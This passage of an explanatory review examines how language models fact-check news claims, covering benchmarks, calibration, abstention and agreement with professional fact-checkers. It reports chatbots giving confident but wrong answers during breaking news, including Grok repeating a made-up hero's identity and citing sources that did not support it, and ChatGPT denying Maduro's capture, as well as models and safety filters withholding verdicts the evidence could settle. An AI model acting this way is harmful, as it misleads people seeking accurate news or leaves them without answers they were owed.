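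The overall average has a similar problem. It gives equal weight to 12 scores, two of which reward a model for guessing the final truth three days before the headline. Xu and colleagues describe this guessing as a stress test for hallucination and warn against reading it as a sign of skill, yet they include both scores in the average used to rank models. On that average, Qwen3-235B comes first and GPT-5.2 fourth. If we average only the six scores that depend on the available evidence, GPT-5.2 comes first with 76.0 and Qwen3-235B second with 74.0.

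### Headlines as evidence

To respect copyright, the researchers kept only the title, source and date of each article. A model therefore has to judge a claim from an average of about 34 headlines.

The study found that GPT-5.2 errs mainly through caution. Given evidence up to the headline date, it correctly rejected 83% of the 1,390 fake claims and called only three of them real. It answered "ambiguous" to 147 and returned nothing for 83, which the study attributes to the model's safety filters.

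Some of that caution may have been correct. One example was a claim that a US diplomat had demanded in private talks that Israel free 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" because the coverage did not clearly corroborate it. Xu and colleagues count this as an error and say that official minutes in the evidence contradict the claim. But the evidence is a list of 28 headlines, and headlines can rarely rule out something said in private.

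The labels partly reflect how o4-mini was told to write the claims. It was told to fabricate details such as numbers and quotes for fake claims, and to add an unverifiable motive, cause or small incident for ambiguous ones. Either instruction can produce a claim about a secret that no headline would mention. In the data on Royal Lodge, Andrew Mountbatten Windsor's home, the claim that his lease was secretly renewed for ten years is labelled "fake", while the claim that he refused to let cleaners into the west wing is labelled "ambiguous". A reader with only the headlines would struggle to explain why the labels differ.

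Models may also be able to guess the label from a claim's wording, as they seem to on ClimateCheck, because ambiguous claims often contain phrases like "specifically to" or "strategically timed". Running the models on the claims alone would show how much the wording helps.

Mistakes also got past the human reviewers. One background note says Joe Biden's administration was leading the United States in November 2025, and a claim that the Louvre theft happened in July is labeled "real", although the theft happened in October. The benchmark covers only text and relies mostly on English-language sources.

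### Swapping names to detect memorisation

The November events happened after GPT-5.2's training data ended in August 2025, so it could not have memorised their outcomes. Later models could, because the claims and labels are now public. To detect such contamination, Xu and colleagues have an LLM replace the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones. "Trump", for example, becomes "Wannetta". A model that relies on the evidence should give the same answer to both versions. They combine two measurements:

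SSA factor = Δ × overturn rate × 100

SSA stands for Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier. Δ is the drop in the model's score when the names change, and the overturn rate is the share of its answers that change.

To test the method, the researchers trained three models on LiveFact's answers. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy with the latest evidence from 77.0% to 99.9%, but its accuracy fell to 84.8% when they changed the names. Its average drop over all 12 scores was 0.152 and its overturn rate was 0.340, which gives an SSA factor of 5.2, up from 0.08 before the extra training. The other two models' factors rose from 0.2 or less to 6.7 and 5.3.

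The method detects blatant memorisation, but a low factor does not prove that names have no influence. Before the extra training, swapping names raised Qwen3-30B's early accuracy from 64.6% to 81.6% when marked against the evidence, and lowered it from 55.2% to 46.9% when marked against the final truth. Evidently the model abstained more often when it did not recognise the names. Δ averages such rises and falls, so they partly cancel. The reported overturn rate of 1.5% also seems wrong, since accuracy cannot rise by 17 points unless at least 17% of the answers change.

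### Later months and other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 4,222 claims from December 2025 and eight of the open models, and found almost the same pattern. In the earliest set, 83.7% of the claims were ambiguous. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.1, got 82.8% right, again slightly less than a program that always abstains would. Llama 3.3 70B got 22.6%. They have since released claims for January and February 2026, as *livefact 2026 01* and *livefact 2026 02*, but without model scores. Many of the ambiguous claims are still about invented motives, such as the claim that Thailand released 18 Cambodian soldiers specifically to create goodwill before talks in China. All the published results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may abstain more sensibly.

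Other recent benchmarks use fresh or dated claims, but they do not test abstention in the same way. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is built from Community Notes, which X users write and rate to add context to posts. It has 15,992 claims in five languages, and the researchers can regenerate it from newer notes. Models can answer only "true" or "false", so they cannot abstain. Grok 4.3 scored a macro F1 of 0.54 when answering directly, 0.72 with extended reasoning and 0.84 with web search. The researchers waited about three months for the notes' ratings to settle, so evidence leakage may have raised the scores with search.

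*VeriTaS* (2026) adds 1,000 claims every quarter, with text, images and video in 54 languages, and generally recommends only the newest quarter for reliable testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents 1,913 Japanese claims taken from LLMs' answers, each with a label that holds for a stated date. Only some of the six LLMs it tested responded to that date. The date is always the day the researchers collected the evidence, so the benchmark cannot show what a model would have answered a week earlier.

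### Calibration

LiveFact records only a label. A system can also report how confident it is, which lets users decide how sure it must be before they rely on it. This works best if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that calibration is difficult for LLMs partly because they spread probability over many possible outputs. "The flood killed 40 people" and "Forty people died in the flood" are the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability.

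Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, uses a standard measure of poor calibration. It sorts claims into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system checks 100 claims. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95, but it gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70, but it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The system is overconfident in both groups. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

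Even when a system's calibration error is low, its confidence scores may not show which verdicts to distrust. This system gets 78 of the 100 claims right, so if it reported a confidence of 0.78 on every claim, its calibration error would be zero. Good calibration on old claims may also fail to carry over to a new event, because a system tuned on settled claims has rarely had to handle a claim that nobody can yet check.

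### Answering fewer claims to make fewer errors

A system can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the system answers only when its uncertainty is below a set threshold. Two numbers describe the results: coverage, the share of claims the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

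If the system in the example answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 22%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it answers only the first 60 claims, and its risk falls to 10%. It leaves the other 40 unanswered, including 24 that it would have got right.

How much risk falls depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions. On one set, with risk held at 10%, a small Qwen model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when confidence was based on the probability it gave its answers, but 46.3% when it checked its own answers. On a different set, self-checking was less effective than another probability-based measure. Even with that measure, risk was 37.5% at 80% coverage and 25.7% at 50%.

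A system can lower its risk by refusing more claims, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at equal coverage. Yang's results show why this matters. His GPT-5.4 system, which can answer "uncertain", answered 89 of 95 claims and got 97.8% of those right. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 97.9% right. Each made two errors, so abstaining on six claims produced no visible gain. A benefit would have been hard to show on this test, because every claim had a settled answer and GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right even without search.

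Coverage can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In a test of citation-checking software, *HALLMARK* (2026) found that rewording the prompt moved one model's rate of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%. A system's safeguards can also change coverage. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave their system small collections of reference evidence, it returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It abstained on 15 of the 33 and gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but the software's validation rules overturned those verdicts.

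One of those claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule requires at least one passage that the model has rated as agreeing with the verdict. The software found none, so it changed the answer to "not enough information". The rule blocked a false verdict, but a user would wrongly conclude that the evidence was missing. On AVeriTeC, such rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

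The right coverage also changes from day to day as an event unfolds. By LiveFact's labels, a perfect system would give a definite verdict on 16% of the November claims three days before the headline, 64% on the day of the headline and 66% three days later. A confidence threshold that gives sensible coverage on the headline date could therefore be much too low three days earlier, unless the system's confidence falls when evidence is missing.

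## Do language models reach the same verdicts as professional fact-checkers?

Language models usually reach the same verdicts as professional fact-checkers when the models can look up the professionals' articles, but much less often when they cannot. This agreement does not directly measure accuracy, because professionals who check the same post often disagree.

### Fifteen models and six labels

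DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 LLMs 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of its source, then chose one of PolitiFact's six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). It could also answer "not enough information".

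The researchers tested every model with the claim alone, and some with web search. They then added summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. GPT-3.5 had summarised 24,451 of the articles, and software picked the summaries most similar to the claim. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models, and the last column gives their scores with six summaries.

| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
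|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

Given only the claim, GPT-4o chose the same label as PolitiFact 27% of the time. Always answering "false" would have matched PolitiFact 31% of the time. Models trained to reason at length did slightly better overall, but reasoning cannot supply a figure that a model never learned, and Gemini's reasoning version scored lower than its ordinary one.

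The prompt also left out the date of the statement, so some of the errors in the first column may be due to the test.

The gains from web search varied greatly by company, though DeVerna and colleagues call them moderate. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and lowered Gemini's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its answers, which suggests that it made little use of search.

All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the first two columns are a poor guide to what current models can do.

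### What the score of 0.90 measures

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article about the claim being tested. For 98% of the claims, that article's summary was among the six. The model only had to match the claim to its existing fact-check and copy the verdict.

GPT-4o matched professional fact-checkers' verdicts well, with an average precision of 0.97 and an average recall of 0.85. The labels it gave were nearly always right, and most of its misses were probably claims on which it abstained. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38, even though its prompt contained the answer.

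DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that most of these models can find and apply a verdict someone else has reached. Giving the models summaries of the evidence without the verdict would have tested whether they could reach it themselves.

GPT-4o's result with web search has a similar weakness. In 46% of its answers, it linked to the exact PolitiFact article on the claim, a clear case of evidence leakage. Among the answers with links, the share was 72%.

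On the first day of a new event, there is no article to find, and DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test this situation. The closest case in their data is the small group of claims for which the software failed to retrieve the matching summary. The models should usually have abstained on these claims, but they often gave a verdict, and they often abstained on claims whose summary they did have. Judging the models this way is a little harsh, because another summary or the model's own knowledge could sometimes have settled the claim.

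Since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters have questioned versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Some wrong answers became right once the models could use the article, and others stayed wrong. Full Fact concluded that LLMs are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially in breaking news.

### Six labels or two

The number of labels greatly affects how well a model appears to do. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 agreed with PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only labels were true and false. On the six-label scale, it correctly labeled just 10% of "true" claims and 47% of "mostly true" ones. Part of the difference arises because random guessing is right half the time with two labels and a sixth of the time with six.

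Some errors on a six-label scale, such as calling a "pants on fire" claim "false", hardly matter to a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the claim. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o achieved the best result, a macro F1 of 0.92, when it had both web search and PolitiFact's summaries. About 300 of its roughly 500 errors were on "pants on fire" claims, and it probably called most of these "false".

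Merging the labels creates a different problem, because "half true" has to be assigned to one of the remaining labels. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, count it as false. On their scale, Channel 4's half-true verdict on George Osborne's income claim would become "false", and a model that answered "true" would be marked as wrong as if it had accepted a complete invention. A model that answered "false" would get full credit, even if it had missed what Osborne got right.

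People also find the middle of the scale hard, even when they only have to read a verdict. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies on X by whether Grok had called a post true, called it false, given a mixed answer or declined to judge. The two agreed on 84% of the replies, and on 99% of the 72 that both had sorted as either true or false. The second figure excludes every reply that either person sorted as mixed or as declining to judge, so it does not show that they would have agreed on 99% of all 100 replies if they had been given only two labels.

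### Thirty languages

The claims PolitiFact checks are nearly all in English and mostly about American politics. Saju and colleagues tested five LLMs on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that fact-checking organisations had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had no web search and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

The study also separates factual statements from opinions. For example, "Unemployment is 6%" would be a factual statement and "the government has wrecked the economy" an opinion. GPT-3.5 classified 60% of the claims as opinions. In a hand check of 50 claims, it had classified 48 correctly.

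| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave one | Factual statements | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 43% | 61% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it answered, but it left so many claims unanswered that it gave the correct verdict on only about 42% of all claims. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was correct on 58%.

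All five models did 10 to 19 points worse on factual statements. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge a claim largely by its tone and plausibility, which helps with a sweeping opinion but not with an exact figure. They did not test this explanation in an experiment.

The opinions may also have been false more often, which would favour a model that tends to answer "false", but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When the researchers controlled for the claim's language, its age and the fact-checkers' original label in a regression for GPT-3.5, the odds of a correct answer were still 2.7 times as high for opinions. Web search would probably narrow the gap, since a model could then look up facts such as an unemployment rate.

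The models' accuracy also varied widely by language. GPT-3.5's error rate, for example, was 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German, but 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian, about the rate expected from guessing at random between the two possible verdicts.

These groups of claims differ in subject as well as language, because different organisations chose and checked them. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 37% of claims on the economy and environment, compared with 22% of those on health. In the regression, however, the odds of a correct answer in Arabic were still less than half those in English. Newer models are much better at most languages, so the exact gaps are out of date, but a score on English claims is still weak evidence of how well a system performs in Serbian.

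GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were also more accurate on claims made after their training cut-offs than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found the same surprising pattern on PolitiFact.

### How often professionals agree with each other

These tests all treat the published verdict as correct. One way to check this is to have several professionals judge the same posts separately.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared language models' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers as part of a study of about 1.7 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity. On a sample of 100 posts, the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly lower. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through the developer interface agreed with the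 fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

A later version of the study, from September 2026, used 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Much of the change since the first version comes from the fact-checkers, whose agreement with each other fell by nearly five points.

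It would be wrong to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy. Suppose that each post has one correct verdict out of three, that each professional finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent and equally likely to land on either wrong verdict. Two professionals then agree if both are right, or if both make the same mistake:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² ÷ 2

An agreement of 0.593 gives p = 0.75, so each professional is right about three-quarters of the time. If Grok is right with probability q, its agreement with a professional is

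agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ 2

and 0.579 gives q = 0.73. A perfect checker, with q = 1, would agree with each professional only 75% of the time. The estimate for the professionals does not depend much on the number of labels. It is 72% with two and approaches 77% with very many.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of this calculation. If Grok and the professionals read the same mistaken news report, they will all reach the same wrong verdict, and their true accuracy will be lower than the formula implies. This is most likely in the first days of an event, when nearly every report relies on the same few sources.

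Three people working separately may also disagree more than fact-checking organisations do, because organisations like PolitiFact decide their verdicts collectively.

The chatbots Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. On posts both rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time and opposite verdicts, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time. They disagreed less directly on the remaining third or so.

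### Disagreement among newer models

*Beyond Benchmarks* (August 2026) tested more recent models, all with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The models judged 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform whose staff took part in the study. They rated each claim as of the day the user submitted it, on a five-label scale from true to false, and could not abstain.

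The study has no human verdicts, so it measures only whether the models agree with each other. All five gave the same label on 37% of the 997 claims with usable answers. On another 40%, their labels were at most one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". On the remaining 23%, they were at least two steps apart, including 3% where one model answered "true" and another "false".

These figures also set a limit on accuracy, because models that give different labels cannot all be right if each claim has one correct label. If the most common answer were always correct, the five models' average accuracy would be about 77%, and it cannot be higher than that. Many of the errors would be small, however, such as confusing "true" with "mostly true".

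Some of the disagreement arises because the models use the scale differently. Gemini chose one of the three middle labels for 16% of the claims, and Sonar did so for 56%. All five models agreed on 54% of the claims that most of them rated "true", but on only 5% of those that most rated "mostly true".

The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so these ratings were little help in picking out the disputed claims. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer for 145 claims, so its results include answers the researchers got from Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

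### Is agreement the right target?

Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are still the best reference available for thousands of political claims. Fact-checkers look for primary sources and publish their reasons, so others can find their mistakes. But if models are scored on how often they agree with these verdicts, a model can get a perfect score by copying the fact-checkers' errors and will lose a point for correcting one.

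A model with web search can also lose a point by finding a figure that officials have revised since the fact-check appeared.

Comparing models with published fact-checks also tests them only on claims that professionals chose to check. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations rated 8% of the claims they checked as true. Among posts that X users asked Grok about in early 2026 and that received a clear verdict, Grok called 51.4% true. Some of Grok's verdicts were surely wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the public asks about many more true claims than fact-checkers write about. A model could agree closely with PolitiFact and still reject too many of the true claims that people ask about.

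A chatbot's agreement with PolitiFact will not reassure people who distrust PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites GPT-4o cited tended to be reliable but, judging by who had shared them on Twitter, left-leaning. PolitiFact's own site scored −0.3 on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The scores reflect who shares a site and do not show that the verdicts are biased.

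A better reference would combine several professionals' verdicts. With three professionals, under the assumptions above, at least two would be right on about 84% of posts, compared with 75% for one person. Researchers could also record how the professionals split, then penalize a model slightly for choosing "half true" when one of them had done so, and heavily for choosing a verdict that none of them chose. Dropping the disputed claims would be simpler, but it would remove many of the hard cases that a test should include.

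Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) scores chatbot answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility instead of using verdict labels. Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, faults that a single label would hide. However, people must read and score every answer, and 22 questions about British life are too few to rank the chatbots or predict how they would handle a new event.

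## How do chatbots perform when the public asks them about the news?

On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the site's chatbot. These questions differ from benchmark claims because users choose the posts, often while the news is still breaking, and nobody has confirmed beforehand that the evidence can settle them. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have run several large tests of chatbots on news questions. The chatbots' error rates range from under 10% to 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the tests were run.

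### What people ask

For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between users and Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the first months after X let users tag the chatbot in replies. They used a language model to sort the requests by purpose. The most common purpose, at 36.6%, was to get information, such as who was in a picture. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of requests, tried to start or win a debate in 12.5%, and joked in 9.9%. About 80% of the requests were replies to an existing post, and most were not in English.

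About 77% of the users in the sample had asked Grok only once. The true share is probably lower, because a random sample misses many of the other requests that frequent users made.

Wack and Warren studied only verification requests. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After removing deleted posts and requests made deep inside conversations, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. Nearly 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a factual claim was true. About 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and slightly fewer were about quotations.

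Many of the questions concerned fast-changing subjects. A keyword program could assign a topic to about 17,000 of the posts, and half of these were about war, geopolitics, politics or government. A language model classed 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post rather than to get an answer.

### Fifty-nine seconds and seven hours

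Grok's median reply in this sample took 59 seconds. X's other check, Community Notes, is much slower because a note appears under a post only after enough other users have rated it helpful. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. The real gap is probably longer, because the sample contains only a tenth of the requests and may have missed the earliest one. On posts that received any note, the median first note was written half an hour after the request, so the rating process probably causes most of the delay.

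By October 2026, contributors had written notes on 15.6% of the questioned posts, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. The second figure makes Community Notes look slightly worse than it is, because X's rules do not allow it to display notes confirming that a post is accurate, and Grok judged about half of the posts to be true. Among the posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, and readers of the rest had no note to compare with Grok's reply.

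They also had little means of checking the reply. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. These shares are approximate because a language model did the counting, but Grok cited sources far less often than professional fact-checkers, who publish theirs.

Grok rarely abstained. It gave a verdict of true or false in 78% of its answers, and only 2.1% of posts received nothing but refusals to judge. The study did not establish which posts the evidence could settle, so we don't know how often Grok should have declined.

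To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, another chatbot with web search. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because both chatbots may find the same mistaken page, and Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers considerably less often than with Perplexity.

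### A night of changing answers

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A video of a bystander wrestling a gun from one of the attackers spread quickly. According to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, news organisations and the authorities in Sydney confirmed that the video was genuine, and local outlets named the man as Ahmed al Ahmed. A newly created website instead credited an "Edward Crabtree".

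Startup Daily, an Australian business news site, followed what happened when people asked Grok who the man was.

| When | Grok's answers |
|---|---|
| At first | Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional from Sydney |
| Over the next hour or so | The same answer to several other users |
| Then | Either Crabtree or al Ahmed |
| Later | The Crabtree story is "AI-generated fake news" |
| 4 am on Monday, hours after that | Occasionally Crabtree again |

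The Crabtree story came from a single unknown website, so the right verdict at the start was "not enough evidence". Grok instead repeated the story in detail, including the man's job and his two gunshot wounds. Information Age dates the first error to early on Monday morning and reports that the answers gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected Grok. Even then, two people asking the same question that night could get opposite answers. A test that asked Grok only once would have missed this variation.

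Reliable sources also disagreed on some details. EBU Spotlight describes al Ahmed as a 43-year-old fruit shop owner, while The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) calls him a 44-year-old tobacco store owner. A chatbot could have cited a respected source for either version.

Grok made other errors about the attack. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok identified a picture of al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and cited media such as CNN. A chatbot can therefore cite a source that does not support its answer. Grok also identified footage of the attack as footage of a tropical cyclone, and corrected this only after another user pressed it to look again.

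Three weeks later, some chatbots made the opposite mistake and denied an event that had happened. At about 2 am on 3 January 2026, US helicopters flew over Caracas amid reports of explosions. Hours later, Donald Trump posted that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes a test of four chatbots just before 9 am Eastern time, about eight hours after the explosions. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* recounts that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini were right.

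By then, evidence of Maduro's capture was easy to find, so the chatbots that denied it had failed to use it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes one denial that described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025", which suggests that the model relied on its training data or on old pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) points out that products with web search are not necessarily designed to handle urgent news well. Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots about the capture two days later and found most of them accurate, but ChatGPT's answer was still ambiguous.

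Making chatbots slower to believe surprising reports would have helped with Crabtree, but would have made the denials about Maduro more likely. The two reports differed in their source, which was an unknown website for Crabtree and the US president for Maduro. Even the source is an imperfect guide, because governments also make false announcements.

Journalists wrote about both cases because the chatbots had failed, and they rarely report correct answers, so we can't estimate an error rate from either case.

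### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact tests chatbots more systematically, questioning them just before it publishes a fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months, its reporters recorded 39 major errors.

Full Fact's list has 33 errors from before publication, and 27 of those concern pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Four models mistook a video of a march in London in September 2025 for one of a march in May 2026. The list often groups several models' mistakes into one entry, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. But Full Fact does not state how many questions it asked, so the count doesn't give an error rate. The mix of claims is also unusual, because pictures and videos account for most of these errors but only a small share of what people ask Grok to verify.

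The other six errors came after publication, and five of them were repeats. For instance, two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth as coming from the Artemis II moon mission. In the sixth error, which was new, Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

The drop from 33 errors to six suggests the fact-checks helped a great deal. Other reports may have appeared in the meantime, but several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles.

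Google and OpenAI both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the interface for software developers, and some of the Gemini models were old. Google added that its public website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had published its articles, so it cannot show what a user would have seen on the first day. OpenAI objected that Full Fact supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This objection is stronger, because a model that cannot open a link has to judge an image without access to it.

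*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) also used false claims from the news, but its results were more favourable. NPR, an American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

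Overall, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

This is good evidence that a chatbot is no worse a starting point than a page of links, but the two failure rates measure different things. A page of links passed if at least one relevant result did not simply repeat the falsehood, even if several others did. A chatbot's answer passed if it challenged the story anywhere. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not question it until the sixth paragraph. The 30 questions also cover only 15 stories,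 so one or two difficult stories could change the rates noticeably.

The summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Google's were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those. Microsoft told NPR that it encourages users to check the sources, but checking them doesn't always help. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries.

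Timing probably explains much of the difference between NPR's results and Full Fact's. NPR collected its answers in mid-July 2026, when some of the narratives were seven months old and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one, so the test was closer to Full Fact's second round than to its first. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Wack and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

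One of NPR's experts, Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. That worked in the Grok cyclone example, but only because somebody already suspected the first answer was wrong.

### Answers that were right last month

Many errors about the news involve no false story at all. The chatbot gives an answer that used to be correct.

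The largest test of this kind is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), conducted with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Without knowing which product had written each answer, they found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. About a third of the answers had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy, including outdated facts.

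DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) gives two examples of wrong answers to the German broadcaster's own questions. One named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and the other named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. A model with search could have avoided both errors by checking one current page. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers, so the later figure of 45% was some improvement within the year. Because companies have since replaced the models behind all four products, 45% is no longer a good estimate of how often the chatbots go wrong.

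Chatbots still give outdated answers, which were a recurring fault in the ten-week benchmark that Full Fact published in the autumn of 2026. Its 22 hand-scored questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Asking them daily also showed that the same chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next, which a single round of questions would miss. Such changes can be hard to explain, because a company may have updated the model or the search may have returned different pages.

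Voting rules are a good test of whether a chatbot has current information, because officials publish them clearly but they differ between states and change between elections. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products, using questions from Google's most common suggested searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one example, reported in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that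 were later than the real ones.

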